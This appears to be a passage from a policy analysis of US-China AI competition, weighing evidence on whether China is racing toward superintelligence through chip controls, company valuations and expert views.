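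Domestic politics limits Trump more visibly than Xi. WGCU reports that voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres in the November midterm elections, and that a series of technology outages led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. These pressures could favour guardrails, but Trump wants more data centres in the United States and does not want to reduce the value of its technology companies. Within his cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, so Trump's successors may not share his views.

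The November chip controls also have a domestic explanation, since the administration set out to close loopholes after a spying scandal connected with the chipmaker Nvidia embarrassed it. The controls are therefore weak evidence that Washington had just decided to race harder, although Chinese officials might reasonably read them that way.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They think the United States could lose such a race, and that the race could start a war or cause humanity to lose control of AI. They argue that American talk of a race might cause one.

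Their evidence is that China does not, at least in public, talk or act like a state trying to reach superintelligence before America. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls on either side than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that people associated with the United States created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing for dominance.

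Chinese spending mostly supports them. The state has directed computing power towards particular industrial uses, and leading Chinese AI companies had market values of around $20 billion in May, compared with nearly $800 billion for OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy, says that China sees several races and cares most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and other industries. Most of the insiders the newspaper interviewed thought that Beijing's instructions to its companies reveal its real aims.

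Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, disagrees. He says China has fallen behind because its best laboratories lack computing power, not because it chose to. The laboratories' leaders complain about the shortage, and many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". They would have less reason to despair if they didn't want to reach the frontier themselves. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reports that some Americans even wonder whether China's focus on applications hides a secret programme in the mountains. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

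Remler disputes a claim about the Chinese state, but his evidence is about companies and engineers. Chinese laboratories can want to build superintelligence without their government making it a national priority. Chip purchases give some evidence of the government's priorities. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. A government rushing to build superintelligence would probably buy every chip it could. Beijing seems instead to be preparing for a long competition in which independence from American suppliers matters more than progress over the next year or two. It could still speed up once its own chips are good enough.

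One of Rendall and colleagues' arguments has weakened since October. They saw Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls, including allowing H200 sales, as a sign that the United States was not racing consistently either. The November restrictions tighten controls, although the H200 remains on sale. China has also begun to restrict more of its own technology exports. From 29 December, exporters will need permission to sell certain robots and their software abroad, and restrictions on some AI products may follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*.

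If China isn't racing, the United States has less need to pool development. It could spend longer on safety by itself, as long as its own companies didn't use up the time racing each other. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share solutions to alignment, partly to show Beijing that it doesn't want a race. They recommend starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety, which would do the United States almost no harm even if they are wrong about China.
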